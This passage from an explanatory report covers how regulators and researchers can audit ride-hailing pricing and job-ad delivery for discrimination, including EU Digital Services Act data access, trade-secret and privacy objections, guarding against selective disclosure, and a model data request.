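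Cen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where it worked even when some of its assumptions failed. It applies to systems that classify people, such as hiring screens, and measures disparity as a difference in selection rates. It also treats the data as fixed. A different dispatch rule would change where drivers go, which would change the data, so a plaintiff could not find the rule's effect by extrapolating from smaller models.

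The burden of proof affects how much data a company will want to share. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor estimates a gap of $0.10 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −$0.06 to $0.26. If the law presumes no gap, the company wins and has a reason to limit the data it shares. If the company has to show that the gap is below $0.20, it loses and has a reason to share more data, which could narrow the interval enough to rule out a gap that large.

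### Researcher access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. One route covers publicly available data. Researchers who use it must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, according to the European Commission (2025). The second route covers internal data and is open only to researchers vetted by a national regulator. It opened on October 29, 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported.

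Progress has been slow. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission held the roundtable to help launch the first data requests, so nobody seems to have obtained internal data in nearly seven months. Most applicants wanted social media data, and advertising transparency was among their main subjects. The Commission has enforced the public-data route more actively, fining X and obtaining binding commitments from AliExpress.

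Much of the work falls on Ireland, where many of the platforms are established. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, encourages researchers based elsewhere in the EU to apply first through their home country because the regulator expects so many applications. The regulator must decide whether each project would help people understand "systemic risks", and it can end access if a researcher no longer qualifies, as a legal note on Mondaq explains.

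Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, these need not be exhaustive and should not limit applications. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit the lack of a legal definition of "data" by interpreting it as aggregated, anonymised and predefined data sets. A predefined table of impressions by sex would add little to the public ad archives. To explain a skew in a job ad, a researcher would need the bids, the platform's predictions and the competing ads in each auction.

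Discrimination is among the systemic risks the act covers, so a study of job advertising should be eligible. A study of ride-hailing may not be. *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* (Agence Europe, July 2025) listed 19 companies, including Meta, LinkedIn and Google, but no ride-hailing firm. The number of designated platforms has since reached about 25, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a September lecture by Katrin Weller, who studies digital data access. Weller considers Article 40 helpful but imperfect. It provides access to data, so a researcher could ask for the results of a platform's past experiments. But it does not obviously oblige a platform to run a new one, which limits its use for attributing harm.

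### Secrecy, privacy and independence

Companies' most common objection is that their models and data are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues describe a hypothetical plaintiff who asks for the training data and then for the model, and loses both requests on this ground. Replay avoids much of the problem because the auditor needs only the model's outputs. The company can run a sealed copy on its own computers while an independent custodian holds the copy's digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anybody alters the model. Someone might still be able to build an imitation with enough queries, so a query limit and a confidentiality order would be reasonable.

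Privacy is a stronger objection to decision logs, since a pickup point and a time can identify a passenger. Blurring the records before the auditor sees them would damage the analysis, as Zaccour and colleagues found. It is better for the auditor to analyse exact records in a secure facility and export only totals. The facility can add a little random noise to those totals, a technique called differential privacy. Noise of about ten requests either way makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000, but it would make a count of 30 unreliable.

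Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large platforms. Hall describes field experiments in which Lyft randomly varied prices and waiting times across 14.8 million ride requests. The holdout above needs about 135,500 quotes. The main cost is the revenue the company may lose under the alternative rule, which may also worsen service and make passengers wait longer. The company and the auditor should therefore agree on a maximum share of the city to include, an end date and a level of harm at which the trial stops early.

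Selective disclosure is a greater risk to auditors. A company can supply only the data that suit it, for example by choosing a quiet month or omitting cancelled requests. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their data with Uber, partly to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. An auditor should choose the dates at random after they have passed, so that the company cannot prepare for them. The auditor can also send ordinary-looking requests from test accounts and check that they all appear in the log. If the company had dropped 5 per cent of its records at random, the chance that 100 such requests would all appear is about 0.6 per cent.

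A company that provides complete data may still influence the findings. Two of the surge study's five authors worked for Uber, and its main result, that riders gained about $1.60 in benefit for every dollar they spent, was favorable to the company. This doesn't make the result wrong, and Uber had agreed to let the researchers publish their findings, according to UChicago News. But a company also decides which researchers to admit and which questions to allow. Hall calls dependence on such access "a structural constraint on scientific independence" and notes that it makes results harder for others to reproduce.

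To reduce that influence, a regulator or court should choose the auditor, who should publish the analysis plan before receiving any data. The company may check the report for confidential details but should not be able to veto its conclusions. The company should also preserve the data so that a second team can repeat the work. The review that Meta paid for under its housing-ad settlement fell short of this standard.

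### A model data request

A city that wants to know why fares are higher in some neighbourhoods could send a ride-hailing company the request below. For advertising, an auditor would replace fares with impressions, and driver supply with rival bids and the number of eligible people online.

1. **Quotes.** For twelve weeks that the auditor selects at random from the past two years, provide a record of every price shown to a rider, whether or not the rider requested a trip. Include the time to the second, exact pickup and drop-off points, class of service, expected distance and duration, base fare, discount, final price, quoted wait and result. List requests that no driver accepted.
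2. **Market conditions.** For each quote, provide every input the pricing rule used, including nearby drivers, open requests and the surge value before rounding.
3. **Versions and overrides.** Identify the pricing, dispatch and bonus rules in force, any experiment that included the rider or driver, and any business rule or employee that changed the result. Supply a dated list of all changes to these rules.
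4. **Drivers.** Provide the position and status of each logged-in driver every 60 seconds, the bonuses and surge map each driver saw, and any attempt to log in that the company refused.
5. **Group data.** Allow an independent custodian to link the records to census data and, where riders consent, to their own reports of race and sex. The company will not receive the linked file.
6. **Replay.** Keep a working copy of every version for at least three years. Run the auditor's chosen inputs through it, and show that it reproduces a random sample of past quotes to the cent.
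7. **Holdout.** Assign areas and periods at random to an alternative pricing rule and, separately, to an alternative dispatch rule. The auditor and the company will agree on the rules, sample size, length and stopping conditions before the trial begins. Report waiting times and unfilled requests as well as fares.
8. **Completeness.** Explain every missing field and excluded record, and reconcile the totals with the monthly reports the city already receives. A senior officer will certify the answers.
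9. **Publication.** The auditor may publish the methods, results and any refusal to provide data. The company has 30 days to identify personal information or trade secrets, and the custodian, not the company, decides what to remove.
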